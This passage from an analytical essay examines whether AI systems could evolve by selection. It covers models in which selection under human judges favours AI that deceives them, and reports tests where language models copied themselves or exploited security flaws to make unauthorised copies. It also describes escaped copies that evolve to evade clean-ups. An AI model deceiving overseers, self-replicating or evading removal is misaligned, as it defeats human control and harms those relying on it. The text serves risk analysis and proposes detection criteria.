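They also argue that developers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, which may not reveal rare failures. For example, a model that fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks. Over a million tasks in use, it would fail about 100 times. Boudry replies that dog breeders also chose animals by their appearance and behaviour, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a missed fault in an AI model can affect far more people than one in a single dog, because every copy of the model has it.

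The most important disagreement is about deception. Boudry says that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing markings need not intend to deceive, because the markings spread when moths that had them left more offspring. He argues that deceiving people does not affect whether a deployed language model is copied in the future, and that when the model appears to lie, it is continuing a story in which lying makes sense.

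This may be right about a single conversation, but it conflicts with another of his arguments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that deception lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that deceive. If so, deception affects which versions of a model survive. But companies can act only against deception they detect, so their response could favour honest models, models whose deception is harder to detect, or some of each. Ofria's test, for instance, favoured Avida programs that hid their speed.

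### Selection through human judgement

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each successor gets, so people still act as breeders. Harris shows that if deceiving human judges increases a system's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce, selection favours both ability and deception.

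A simplified example, without the self-design, shows why. Suppose each system has a real usefulness of 1 or 2 and makes that many copies of itself per generation, plus one more if it misleads the judges. This gives four types, which start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly.

| Type | Copies per generation | Share at start | Share after 5 generations | Share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
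| Less useful, honest | 1 | 25% | 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |
| Less useful, deceptive | 2 | 25% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| More useful, honest | 2 | 25% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| More useful, deceptive | 3 | 25% | 78.9% | 96.6% |

The judges do get more useful systems, so they might think their method was working.

In Harris's full model, fitness may not rise, because a system may design worse successors. Harris shows that fitness approaches the highest level the systems can reach if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The model leaves out communication between systems and cannot predict how much deception would add to fitness in practice.

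Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance on a well-defined task, which would remove the reward for impressing a human judge. This may not be enough, because Ofria's test was automatic and programs still evolved to get around it. An objective measure also has to reflect what the system does outside the test.

### When helping people pays

Selection can also favour AI systems that help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages whose members either help people, which slows their own copying, or use all their resources to copy themselves. Members of a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure can stop them all. If people then restore the helpful members first, helping people improves a member's chances of recovering from such a failure.

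Suppose that in nine periods out of ten everything works, and a self-directed system leaves 2 copies while a helpful one leaves 1.5. In the remaining period the whole lineage fails, and people restore every helpful system but no others. If a share *h* of the lineage is helpful, its long-run growth per period is

(2 − 0.5*h*)^0.9 × *h*^0.1.

A lineage with no helpful members dies out at the first failure. One with only helpful members grows by a factor of 1.44 per period, but the fastest-growing mixture, with 40% helpful, grows by a factor of 1.55. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness, though not as much as people might want.

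The advantage depends on AI systems needing people. If half of the self-directed systems in this example could restore themselves after a failure, a lineage with no helpful members would grow by 1.74 per period, and selection would favour having none. Lo and Zhao find the same weakness when people cannot tell which systems are helpful. They also find that very strong penalties can backfire by making it more worthwhile to evade detection than to comply.

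These results depend on simplified assumptions, but they clarify Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument. Human control over AI reproduction favours good behaviour only while AI systems depend on that control and people can judge them accurately.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, one of the closest existing systems to an ecosystem. It evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. As Boudry explains, partly by quoting their paper, it works as follows:

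1. The system picks an agent from an archive.
2. A language model rewrites the agent's code to make a new version.
3. The system tests the new version on benchmarks, which include fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises.
4. Test results largely determine which agents get to produce further versions.

The agents' code varies, and each new version inherits its parent's code, including changes made in earlier rounds. Some agents have more descendants than others because of their benchmark results. The machine therefore meets Lewontin's conditions. A language model writes the changes, so they are not random. The process can also improve the agents' ability to modify themselves, so selection for coding skill can speed up later evolution, which never happened in Tierra.

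Boudry objects that people chose the benchmarks. An agent that was good at acquiring computers or avoiding deletion would have no advantage unless it also scored better. This makes the machine a breeder scenario by Müller and colleagues' own definition, so Boudry is right to classify it that way. Their claim that such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem is still reasonable, because the machine automates variation and inheritance, leaving the choice of benchmarks as the main human control.

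The last step to selection without human control could be small. Suppose someone let the agents sell their work online and rent servers with the income. Agents that earned more than their servers cost could run more copies, and the others would shut down when they ran out of money. The code might stay the same, but customers, prices and competing agents would determine which versions spread, and no one person could change the criteria. If the agents found customers and servers by themselves, nobody would be supervising their reproduction either.

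### If a population escaped

According to Müller and colleagues, language models in some tests have copied themselves without explicit instructions or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but think it could allow an ecosystem to begin.

If AI systems began to evolve without human control, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose one escaped copy in 1,000 has a change that helps it hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and both types then regrow at the same rate. The ratio of hidden to ordinary copies rises 50-fold with each clean-up, so the hidden type would make up 4.8% of the population after one clean-up, 71% after two and 99% after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. A clean-up that removed every copy would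 avoid the problem, which is one reason Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

Boudry accepts this reasoning and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the software that detects them have competed for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

The comparison with parasites holds only if the attacker needs its victim. Tierra's parasites needed their hosts, but its hyper-parasites could copy themselves on their own, and they drove the parasites to extinction. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems can eliminate people only if the systems can recover without human help. Today's AI systems depend on data centres, electricity and chip factories that people run, so Boudry's comparison is more convincing now than it would be if machines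 could maintain all of these.

### How to recognise an ecosystem

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking a deployed system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself without help.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one copy to the next.
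- Something changes those features, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, market success or survival favour some versions over others.
- It has access to resources such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

These properties show that a population could evolve without supervision, but a system could have all five while people still decided which copies survived. To show that a deployed population had actually entered the ecosystem scenario, researchers would need further observations:

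1. Copies continue to make copies over many generations after their developers and users have stopped approving or knowingly supporting them.
2. Offspring resemble their parents in features that affect copying, such as how they obtain computing power.
3. Versions with certain features leave more descendants than chance would explain. Researchers could estimate the effect of chance from a neutral population, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.
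4. The successful features are ones that no person or company selected. The clearest example would be a population that became harder to remove after each clean-up.

AI systems that kept copying themselves would come under natural selection only if the copies varied. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without producing such variation. A single model that escaped and copied itself exactly would not produce it either, however much damage it did.

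Researchers could check the last observation by keeping samples from before and after a clean-up and exposing both to the same removal method in a sealed network. If the later copies and their offspring survived more often, selection would be a better explanation than luck. Ray used much the same method when he pitted one type of program against another. Outside a sealed network, researchers would also need to know which copies descended from which, so Rana and Singh want developers to record the prompts, memories, tools and model changes that each version inherits.
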